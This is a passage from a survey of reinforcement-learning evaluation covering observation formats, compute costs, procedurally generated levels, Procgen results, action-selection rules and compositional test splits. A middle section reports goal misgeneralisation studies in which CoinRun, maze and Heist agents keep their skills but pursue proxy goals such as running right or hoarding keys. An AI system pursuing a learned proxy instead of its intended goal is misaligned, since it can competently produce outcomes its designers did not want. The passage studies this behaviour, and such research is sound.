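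Changing the presentation can also change the information the agent receives. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021) converted Touchdown, in which an agent follows written directions through Google Street View, into a symbolic form. A program labels each part of the panorama by type, and the agent receives a grid of these labels. Agents trained on the labels reached the destination in 9.7% of episodes, compared with 4.3% for agents trained on features taken from the images. However, a human expert using the symbolic version succeeded only 61.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that the labels leave out details that the directions mention, such as colour.

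In another of their tests, agents learned household tasks from text descriptions of a simulated kitchen and carried out 21.0% of new instructions. The researchers then moved the same agents to a 3D version and wrote the descriptions from the objects in view. Success fell to 11.2% when the program identified every object perfectly, and to 3.0% when a trained object detector identified them. Recognition errors explain only the fall from 11.2% to 3.0%, so the 3D version must also be harder in some other way.

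*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to offer one task in many forms. It provides 37 generated grid-world tasks, in areas such as navigation, planning and memory, at four levels of difficulty. Every state is available as a grid of text characters, a description in English, a structured list of objects, an image and a set of numerical arrays. A score of 0 matches a random agent, and 1 matches a scripted solution. The language models in the table are small or economical, far from the strongest of 2026.

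| Agent | Form of observation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, answers immediately | character grid | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasons before answering | character grid | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasons before answering | English description | 0.181 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasons before answering | character grid | 0.309 |
| PPO, trained from scratch on each task | image | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on scripted solutions, answers immediately | character grid | 0.447 |

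Only the character grid and the English description can be compared directly, because Berseth ran the same models on both. Every model scored higher on the grid, though for Qwen3.5-4B the difference is within the margin of error (the 95% interval around 0.228 runs from 0.16 to 0.29). Asking the model to reason first had a much larger effect, raising its score on the grid about tenfold. PPO's score on images is weak evidence about images, because PPO trained for 2 million steps on each task at each difficulty level, while GPT-5 mini had no training on the tasks.

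Berseth also warns that the five forms do not contain the same information. In the image, for instance, some tiles can hide others. In the paper's example state, the character grid shows every wall, but the English description gives only the keys, doors and goal, with their distances. A model planning a route from that description lacks the wall positions it needs, however well it understands English. The grid's extra information may account for some of its advantage.

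### When abilities interact

The worked example multiplied the scores for perception and choice of action. Real abilities may not combine this way, and improving one may help a lot or not at all, depending on the others.

In the Playground environment, Colas and colleagues tested two kinds of policy network on identical state vectors. One processes the objects one by one, and the other, a "flat" network, processes the whole scene at once. They trained both with and without goal imagination, in which agents invent their own goals, and measured success on held-out goals.

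| Policy network | Without goal imagination | With goal imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Flat | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Goal imagination had no detectable effect on the flat network's score. If the contributions multiplied, it would have raised that score by the same proportion as the other network's, from 0.17 to about 0.25. A researcher who had tried only the flat network would have concluded that goal imagination does not help.

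In Agentick, by contrast, fine-tuning removed the benefit of reasoning before answering. Reasoning added 0.205 to the score of Qwen3.5-4B as released. After fine-tuning on 250,000 examples from the scripted solutions, the model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it.

Wang and colleagues found an interaction that involves perception directly. Giving their agents the current chemistry as an extra input brought the score close to the ideal player's in the symbolic game, but helped much less in the 3D game. Adding the symbolic list of stones and potions to the 3D agent's input made no difference by itself, but adding both the list and the chemistry brought that agent close to the ideal player too. Better perception therefore helped a great deal, but only when the agent knew the chemistry. This is consistent with the simple model, since a product in which one factor is close to zero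 would behave the same way, but it shows how misleading a single comparison can be.

These results barely weaken premises 1 and 2. Interactions make it even harder to attribute a change in score to one ability, which is a reason to simplify, but they also limit what a simplified experiment can establish. In Playground, goal imagination produced a gain of 25 points for an agent that had perfect information about objects and a network suited to using it. With worse perception, the gain might be smaller, absent, or conceivably larger.

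One remedy is to vary both the mechanism and the other ability, and run every combination, as Colas and colleagues did with the two networks. Detecting an interaction of 10 points, again with σ at 10, takes about 32 runs in each of four conditions, or roughly 126 in all, four times as many as the simple comparison.

### Whether the list of objects is already a solution

A different objection to premise 3 is that a state vector may give the agent much of the answer as well as removing a difficulty. In Playground, the objects arrive already separated, with the same features in the same order, so whatever the network learns about the colour of a cat applies directly to the colour of a cactus. An agent that has to find objects in an image has neither advantage. In a study of how agents generalise to new combinations of colour and object, the input format may therefore account for part of the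 generalisation.

Colas and colleagues openly state that they expect generalisation when objects share attributes, and that they built this assumption into the network that handles each object separately. To answer the objection, they would have to argue that the list is not enough. The flat network received the same numbers but reached only 40% success on training goals, compared with 95% for the object-by-object network.

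That reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the list does not solve the task without a suitable network, but the network that succeeds needs input in a format that no camera produces. Colas and colleagues suggest combining their agent with methods that learn to separate objects in images without labels. The objection would be much weaker if such methods produced equally clean lists.

Alchemy better supports the claim that an agent given a list of features still has substantial learning to do. Even in the symbolic version, also training the agent to predict things such as the number of stones of each kind raised its score almost to the level of the ideal player. This information was already in its input, but the network apparently did not learn to represent it usefully without the extra tasks.

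The fixed grammar raises a similar problem. Each Playground agent still has to learn its small language, which it does in the network that judges whether a sentence is true of a scene. In a preliminary study, Colas and colleagues trained two designs of this network on the same 50,000 recorded episodes. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The object-by-object design scored 0.98 on familiar sentences and 0.64 on held-out ones, while the flat design scored 0.60 and 0.22.

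The two designs had the same grammar and state vectors, but they differed greatly in how well they understood the sentences. Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A list of objects and a fixed grammar hold only the input constant. They make perception and language easier and remove many ways for two agents to differ, but agents can still interpret the same input differently. This matters less when comparing agents with the same network, but it can still matter if the mechanism under study changes what the agent learns about words, for example by leading it to scenes that its partner describes.

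### What a run costs

The last premise about the experiment concerns money and time. Each run by Colas and colleagues took about 36 hours on six processor cores, without a GPU. The whole study took 100 runs, or 2.5 years of processor time, across 12 conditions, eight with ten seeds each and four with five.

Some of those conditions existed only to rule out other explanations. In one, the agents practised random strings of words instead of sensible invented goals. They did no better on held-out goals than agents without imagination, so the benefit of imagination did not come just from adding noise to training. A team that can do only a few runs is likely to drop such a condition first.

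Training on one game in Procgen, a benchmark from the same period, takes about 24 GPU-hours and 60 processor-hours for 200 million steps in hard mode, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Easy mode takes about 3 GPU-hours for 25 million steps. In hard mode, the 126 runs of the worked example would take 3,024 GPU-hours for a single game, or 126 days on one GPU, and even 32 runs would take 32 days. The paper's own experiments used three or four seeds per condition, and it describes its full study of how many training levels an agent needs as needing too much compute to run regularly. By the formula above, with σ at 10 points, three runs per condition can reliably detect only gains of about 23 points or more on any one game.

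Since then, simulators that run entirely on GPUs have changed these figures. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games to run this way. The agent can receive either images or a list of object features, so the computation each requires can be compared directly.

| Environment | One training run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Playground (2020) | full experiment | 36 hours on 6 processor cores |
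| Procgen, hard mode (2019) | 200 million steps | 24 GPU-hours and 60 processor-hours |
| Procgen, easy mode (2019) | 25 million steps | 3 GPU-hours |
| bsuite (2019) | one environment | under 30 minutes on a processor |
| JAXtari, images (2026) | 100 million steps | under 1 hour on one GPU |
| JAXtari, object features (2026) | 100 million steps | under 17 minutes on one GPU |

The rows differ in task, hardware and network, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The two JAXtari rows use the same games and GPU, and training on object features is about three and a half times as fast as training on images. If the dilution in the worked example applied, a researcher would need up to 126 hours for 126 runs from images, and about 9 hours for 32 runs from object features. The learning curves in JAXtari were close to those in the original games when agents trained on images, but differed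 more when they trained on object features.

Small symbolic worlds are no longer the only ones that run fast. *JAXenstein* (2026) reports first-person 3D environments that run about six times as fast as two established ones. *Assistax* (2025) simulates robots that assist people and runs 40 million steps in about 20 minutes. An older simulator takes about 8.3 hours, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways. The environments in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) can run as thousands of parallel copies on one GPU, so researchers can train many seeds and settings at once.

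Writing a fast simulator used to take months of specialised work. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a coding agent do it, and checked each translation by training agents in one version and testing them in the other. Their version of Pong trains an agent at 35.5 million steps per second on one consumer GPU, fast enough to run Procgen's 200 million steps in about six seconds. The method also made training about 22,000 times as fast on a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code. Premise 4 is therefore true, but it supports small worlds in particular less strongly than it did in 2020.

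The case for simplifying the world to save computation is weaker when the agent is large. Karten and colleagues report that simulation takes 50% to 90% of training time in typical reinforcement learning. With their fast simulators and a network of 200 million parameters, simulation took 4% or less, and running and updating the network took nearly all the rest. A simpler world then saves almost no time unless it also allows a smaller network or shorter training. Agentick has a similar imbalance, since generating 500,000 episodes with the scripted solutions took about 8 processor-hours, while running GPT-5 mini for 3,700 episodes cost about $180.

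## Procedural generation and tests on held-out levels

A generator can produce levels that an agent has never seen with almost no extra effort, so held-out levels have become the usual test of generalisation for agents trained in simulation. What such a test shows depends as much on what the generator keeps the same as on what it varies.

### How a generator builds a level

In the Procgen game Heist, the player moves through a maze to steal a gem that lies behind a series of coloured locks. The matching keys are scattered around the maze. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes the parts of the generator, which works in outline like this:

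1. The program feeds the seed to a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns one number into a long, fixed stream of numbers that look random. Every later choice uses the next numbers in the stream, so the same seed always gives the same level.
2. It lays out the maze with Kruskal's algorithm. At first a wall stands between every two neighbouring cells, and each cell is a group of its own. The program goes through the walls in random order. If the cells on either side belong to different groups, it removes the wall and merges the groups. Otherwise the wall stays.
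3. It places the gem, the locks and the keys at random.
4. It makes sure that a player could solve the level.
5. It chooses the background and the artwork.

Kruskal's algorithm removes 8 of the 12 inner walls in a grid of 3 by 3 cells. Whatever order it removes them in, the maze has exactly one route between any two cells. A lock in a corridor therefore seals off everything beyond it, and its key has to be on the player's side. To check that the player can reach the gem, a program can mark every cell that is reachable without a key, add the cells behind any lock whose key is within reach, and repeat until nothing changes. If the gem's cell is still unmarked, the program moves a key or starts again.

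Other Procgen generators make levels solvable as they build them. Climber's generator adds one reachable platform at a time and leaves out any enemy that would make the level impossible. Jumper and CaveFlyer use cellular automata, which typically fill a grid with random rock and air, then repeatedly change each square to match most of its neighbours until caves appear. Jumper's generator also roughens long vertical walls to give the player ledges to climb, and never puts two spikes side by side, because together they could block the way.

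Different seeds do not guarantee different levels. A 3 by 3 grid allows only 192 mazes of this kind. If all were equally likely, 200 training seeds would already cover about 65% of them, and most test mazes would have a layout seen in training. A 5 by 5 grid allows more than 557 million, so the problem disappears quickly as levels grow. In a very small world, though, the researcher needs to compare the levels themselves and not just the seeds.

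### One training level, a few, or all but some

Kirk and colleagues point out that when a generator takes only a seed, the researcher's only real choice is whether to train on one level, a small set of levels, or all levels except some held out for testing.

Training on one level and testing on all the others is the hardest of these setups, and Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that requires it. Procgen's designers did train agents on a single hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, but only to test exploration. Their standard agents earned no reward in 200 million steps.

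With a small training set, an agent plays each level many times and can do well by memorising. Its score on new levels shows how much of its success depended on memorisation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual Procgen split in easy mode, with seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds from 200 upwards for testing. Over 25 million steps, an agent spends an average of 125,000 steps on each training level.

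Researchers commonly hold out only some levels in MiniGrid, NetHack, MiniHack and Alchemy. The agent seldom meets the same level twice, so memorising levels helps little, and a good score mostly shows that the learning algorithm can handle variety. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation. They still recommend it as the default for all of reinforcement learning, because the older practice of testing an agent in its training environment shows even less about generalisation.

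### How many levels an agent needs

The Procgen study measured how the size of the training set affects the gap between training and test return. For each game, agents trained with PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and were then tested on held-out levels. The training steps per level therefore fell from about 2 million with 100 levels to about 2,000 with 100,000 levels.

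Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of training levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and held-out performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Before this, a researcher might reasonably have expected a few hundred levels to force an agent to learn the game itself.

In many games, the score on the training levels also rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size, whereas networks that learn from labelled examples usually find a larger set harder to fit. Procgen's designers suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum. Levels vary widely in difficulty, and an agent that learns to jump on an easy level can use the skill on a harder one. That would also explain why agents trained on a single hard level earned no reward, since they had no easy level to learn from.

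The fixed-sequence experiment in the first section imitated how Atari games present their levels. Every episode began on the same level and any failure ended it, so agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they appeared to improve steadily during training, but the test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the range of levels the generator produces.

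Procgen's designers recommended a fixed test for routine use, with 500 training levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode. They chose 500 because agents start to generalise at around that many levels. Their own agents overfitted heavily in most games, and in some of the others the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels. Larger networks did better on new levels, while a small network common in Atari research almost completely failed to train.

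### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark and still find a gap between training and test scores. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a significant gap in all 16 games for algorithms such as PPO.

Some of the recent gains come from simple changes to the network. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) altered the standard image-processing network to average each final feature map over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about where things are on the screen. The largest network with this change scored 17% higher on new levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. In easy mode, the standard network did nearly as well on the training levels and fell behind mainly on new ones, so the change improved generalisation in particular. Both networks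 still had a gap between their training and test scores.

To compare games with different scoring, researchers rescale each return:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R_max is the best achievable return, or an estimate of it, and R_min is a score that is trivial to get. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.40 on new levels over all 16 games after 25 million steps. Its agent represents situations in a curved geometry that suits branching possibilities. An ordinary network with the same stabilising techniques reached 0.35. Both figures average the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad ones.

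A score of 0.40 comes from a small network that learned from scratch on a few hundred levels with a fixed budget. To estimate R_max, Procgen's designers ran PPO for 8 billion steps on StarPilot and FruitBot, and judged the resulting play to be very close to optimal. Much of the gap between 0.40 and 1 therefore reflects the test's limits on training.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when they name the same benchmark and mode. Trumpp and colleagues use 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps in hard mode, while the original recommendation was 500 levels and 200 million steps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the recommended 500 levels. Papers also differ in how they describe R_min, the raw score that is normalised to zero. Klein and colleagues and Trumpp and colleagues both describe it as the score of a random agent,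 but Procgen's designers obtained it by training a policy that could not see the screen.

The recent paper *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* first studies a simple 2D platform game where the researchers can change the background, the distracting objects or the agent's appearance separately. They found that new visuals mostly shifted the network's internal signals along a few directions that already varied in training, so they added noise along those directions. They then tested this method on Procgen, where everything varies at once, and it beat a standard technique of altering the training images in four of five games.

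### What the generator never varies

If the generator for the room with the plant always put the plant against the left wall, an agent could succeed in every training and held-out room by carrying the water to the left wall and moving along it. Testing the agent in more rooms from the same generator, however many, would not show that it had never learned to look for the plant.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that later became part of Procgen. The player starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward by touching a coin at the far right. The seed changes the platforms and hazards, but the coin is always at the end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level the generator can produce.

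Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the generator so that the coin could appear anywhere within the player's reach. Agents trained on the original levels still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. They argue that the distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

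An agent that runs the length of a level will often hit the coin by chance, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about correcting this failure, makes a similar comparison. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. The agent had apparently not learned that the coin was the goal, even though its training set was ten times as large as the largest that Procgen's designers needed to close the gap in return between training and test levels.

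When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect them anywhere.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze game where the player is a mouse looking for cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear in a small region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. It is therefore hard to predict how much variety in training will be enough.

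#### Which goal the agent learned

Moving the coin in CoinRun can show that an agent isn't seeking the coin, but it doesn't show which goal the agent has. The agent might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall.

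PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates across 950 images. The two networks were trained together on the same reward but learned different proxies for it.

In another variant of the maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training levels did not show whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is clearly wrong. A researcher who wants agents to go to the line has to include levels that separate the two.

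A modified version of Heist produced a subtler error. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Keys were scarce in training, and an agent collects them more often than it opens chests, so collecting keys was probably easier to learn.

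Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Let τ be the agent's behaviour in a test level. They compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that behaviour averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, with p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over fixed policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, researchers calculated how probable a policy's behaviour would be if it came from an agent with a goal and from one without. For a policy that walks to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so the behaviour was several million times as probable for an agent with a goal. For a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed, they were 72 and 69, so a policy without a goal was the better explanation. The calculation quickly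 becomes impossible in larger worlds, so the evidence for a learned goal in CoinRun comes from how the agents behaved in tests like the one with the wall.

For these experiments, the researchers also had to suspect a regularity before they could test for it. They then had to modify Procgen's code, because they could not control the coin's position by choosing a seed.

### Training on one kind of map and testing on another

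A broader way to look for regularities is to train an agent with one generator and test it with a different one. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal in a 2D simulator. The robot's laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction.

Four generators produce the maps, and each guarantees that the robot can get through. The sparse generator scatters obstacles over open ground and keeps a minimum distance between them. The maze generator builds a maze with one route between any two cells, then removes some of the walls to create loops. The graph generator picks random points, joins them into a connected network and turns the links into corridors that meet at odd angles. The tile generator uses Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that fits tiles together according to rules about which may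 be neighbours. This generator has four styles, including warehouses and caverns, and uses only the largest connected area of each map.

Jestel and colleagues trained one policy on each of four generators and a fifth policy on all four, with three random seeds per policy and 100 million steps per run. They then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table shows the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal.

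| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on sparse maps was nearly perfect on new sparse maps, but it succeeded in only 3.3% of maze attempts. In the other 96.7%, it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. Testing only on new sparse maps would have missed this failure. The policy trained on mazes transferred much better, reaching the goal on 84.6% of sparse maps.

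The policy trained on tile maps generalised best, although those maps were not the hardest. Each specialist policy trained on one kind of map and was tested on the other three. The average success rate was 83.7% for the tile policy, 75.0% for graph, 64.0% for maze and 34.5% for sparse. The tile generator produces the most varied maps, with open areas, corridors and scattered obstacles in one layout. The maze policy had learned to move at a speed that suited corridors, so on open ground it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

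The combined policy matched or came close to every specialist on the specialist's own maps, despite having only about a quarter as much practice on each kind. It averaged 91.5%, but it had trained on all four kinds of map, so this result is not evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds. The experiment did not include training on three generators and testing on the fourth, which would have provided that evidence.

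Even the combined policy failed on almost a quarter of the mazes, mostly by running out of time. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues took a policy trained on all four generators and gave it the directions to the next five points on a route computed by a path-planning algorithm. This raised its success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%. The policy had been failing because it could not plan a detour from what its scanner detected, and training on more kinds of map would probably not have fixed that.

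### Reading a score against chance

Scores on test levels are easy to misread, even when the levels are well chosen. Keshari's comparison with random play in Heist can be made in any game. Keshari uses "random floor" for the return a random agent gets on the same levels under the same procedure.

The rule for choosing actions at test time also affects results. A researcher can sample each action according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. The two rules hardly differ when the policy gives one action a probability of 0.98, but they can produce very different play when several actions have similar probabilities.

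Keshari trained agents with PPO on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested each finished network on held-out levels under both rules. The scores in the table are averages over six runs. The column for a blind policy gives R_min, which Procgen's designers measured separately.

| Game | Random floor | Blind policy | Actions sampled | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
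| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds, the same networks scored about half the random floor when they took the likeliest action and five times the floor under the other rule. This happened in all six runs. Taking the likeliest action also lowered scores in CoinRun and Heist but raised them in FruitBot, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

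The most likely action can be worse than a random one if it leads the agent into a loop. Procgen's games are deterministic and these agents have no memory, so an agent that always takes its most likely action and returns to the same state will repeat the loop until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually do something else. Keshari considers this kind of explanation plausible but did not isolate it.

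Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in many games. Miner has only five distinct actions. If a policy gives three ways of moving left a probability of 0.15 each and a single upward move 0.20, choosing the likeliest action moves the agent up, even though moving left has a total probability of 0.45. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the likeliest group. Scores did not improve, and Miner stayed below the floor at 0.47. The groups came from states that random play reached, so they may not be right for every state that a trained agent visits.

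Duplicate actions also inflate a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Researchers often track entropy and take a high value as a sign that training has stalled, but in Miner, 66% of the entropy came from actions with identical effects.

#### What the floor does to a gap

On held-out levels of Heist, the agent finished about 29% when it sampled actions from its policy, no better than random play, which finished about 32%. When it always took the most likely action, it finished about 5%.

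In Heist, the gap between scores on the training levels and the new ones was 1.54 when agents sampled their actions and 0.71 when they took the likeliest ones. Agents taking the likeliest actions scored 1.16 on the training levels and 0.45 on the new ones, while random play scored 3.54 and 3.15. Because both of the agents' scores were far below random play, the smaller gap doesn't show that taking the likeliest actions generalises better.

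Beating the floor is also a modest achievement. The sampled policies clearly beat it in five games (StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), but they scored less than the blind policy in Dodgeball and only slightly more in CoinRun. The blind policy scored 5 points in CoinRun, which means it finished half the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right. Keshari points out that the blind policy is a stricter baseline because it shows what an agent can earn from the game's regularities without looking at anything.

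#### How researchers test their agents

Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for agents of the kind that PPO trains. In nine of these, sampling was inherited from a default setting or the training procedure rather than set explicitly in the test code.

Six of the eleven also reported test scores as a running average during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy. All of them used matching procedures for the training and test scores, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

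Papers still differ in how agents choose actions during evaluation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) evaluates its Procgen agents on the 200 levels they trained on, always taking the most likely action. If readers compare those scores with scores from papers that sample actions, they could mistake a difference in testing for a difference in learning.

Keshari's own experiments cover only half of Procgen's games, in easy mode, with one learning algorithm and three random seeds for each of two network designs. The main training budget of 8 million steps is about a third of the usual one, and the agents were weaker than standard agents, with an average normalised score of 0.19 on new levels. Stronger agents tend to have more deterministic policies, so the rule should matter less for them.

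The pattern still appeared after longer training. In Heist, where the sampled score on new levels was no better than chance after 25 million steps, the score from always taking the most likely action was still below the floor. Procgen's designers published a curve for new Heist levels in easy mode that also ends near 2, so the lack of transfer in this game is not unique to Keshari's agents.

### What a report of a gap must contain

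Keshari's recommendations cover the measurement itself. The experiments with coins and map generators add a requirement about the choice of levels. Together they suggest that a sound report should include:

- the returns on training and held-out levels as well as the difference between them, with the number of training levels, the difficulty mode and the number of training steps;
- scores from one finished version of the policy, not an average taken during training;
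- the rule for choosing actions, which must be the same for both sets of levels;
- a fixed seed for every random choice in the test, including which levels the agent plays;
- the random floor on both sets of levels, measured with the same code, and preferably the score of a blind policy too;
- statistical tests chosen before the analysis and corrected for the number of games;
- at least one set of test levels that breaks a regularity of the training generator, such as the position of the goal.

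The seed used to choose levels can determine whether a single test finds a significant difference between two designs. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three random draws of levels, the p-value for the difference in held-out score ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

With sampled actions, the Heist agents trained for 8 million steps appear to score higher than random play on the training levels, but the difference is not significant after correction for the eight games (p = 0.075). Their gap of 1.54 between training and held-out levels is therefore very weak evidence about how well they generalise.

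## Tests on held-out combinations of familiar parts

Held-out levels from the same generator differ from the training levels only by chance, but a researcher who controls the generator can choose the difference. For example, an agent might practise grasping dogs, grasping cacti and growing dogs, and then be tested on growing a cactus, having met "grow" and "cactus" only separately.

Parts such as "grow" and "cactus" are called atoms, and a combination such as "grow cactus" is called a compound. Compositional generalisation is success on new compounds made of familiar atoms. People do this easily with language. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from earlier work, in which someone who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

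### Two kinds of divergence

Even when a test withholds some combinations, an agent may fail for lack of practice with certain words if the test uses them much more often than training did. Keysers and colleagues therefore require every atom (basic part) in the test set to occur in the training set as well, at a frequency as similar as possible, while the frequencies of the compounds (combinations of atoms) should be as different as possible.

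To check both, they compare two frequency distributions, P for the training set and Q for the test set, using the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in training, qₖ is its share in testing, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a divergence, once for atoms and once for compounds:

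atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5(P‖Q)

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1(P‖Q)

The reason for the two exponents is easier to see if each term of the sum is written as qₖ · (pₖ/qₖ)^α. An item then contributes its test frequency multiplied by a factor that depends on how common it was in training:

| Frequency in training, relative to testing | Factor with α = 0.5 | Factor with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
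| Half | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| One hundredth | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Never occurs | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.5, any mismatch lowers the coefficient considerably, which suits atoms because their frequencies should match. With α = 0.1, an item that was a hundred times rarer in training still keeps 63% of its weight, and only complete absence removes it. Keysers and colleagues used this value for compounds because they cared more about whether a combination appeared in training at all than about how often.

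The smaller exponent also means that swapping the training and test sets changes the compound divergence. If training contains four equally common compounds and the test contains only one of them, the divergence is 0.13, because every compound in the test also appears in training. If training contains only that one compound and the test contains all four, the divergence is 0.71.

Compounds can also be part of larger compounds. If "grow cactus" only ever occurs as part of "grow red cactus", counting both would count the same novelty twice. Keysers and colleagues give a compound less weight the more consistently it occurs within one particular larger compound, so "grow cactus" would have a weight of zero here.

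### Four goals, split three ways

Pairing the verbs "grasp" and "grow" with the objects "dog" and "cactus" makes four goals. The table gives the share of each goal in training and then in testing, for three ways of splitting the goals.

| Split | Grasp dog | Grow cactus | Grasp cactus | Grow dog | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
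| B | 0.45 → 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.33 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0.33 → 0 | 0.33 → 0 | 0.42 | 1 |

In split A, each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The two sets share no goals, so the compound divergence is 1.

Split B reverses the frequencies, and a researcher might expect it to be a hard test. The coefficient for its compounds is:

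C_0.1 = 2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 ≈ 0.12 + 0.72 ≈ 0.85

The divergence is therefore only 0.15. In 1,000 training episodes, the agent would practise "grow dog" about 50 times, so the goal is rare but not new. If Keysers and colleagues had used α = 0.5 for compounds too, the divergence would have been 0.40.

Split C withholds a single goal, which is the most natural way to test whether the agent can grow a cactus, but the words' frequencies then differ between training and testing. "Grow" and "cactus" each make up one word in six in training and one in two in testing. The coefficient for atoms is 2 × √(1/6 × 1/2) ≈ 0.58, which gives a divergence of 0.42, whereas Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02. An agent may fail this test only because it has had half as much practice with "grow" as with "grasp".

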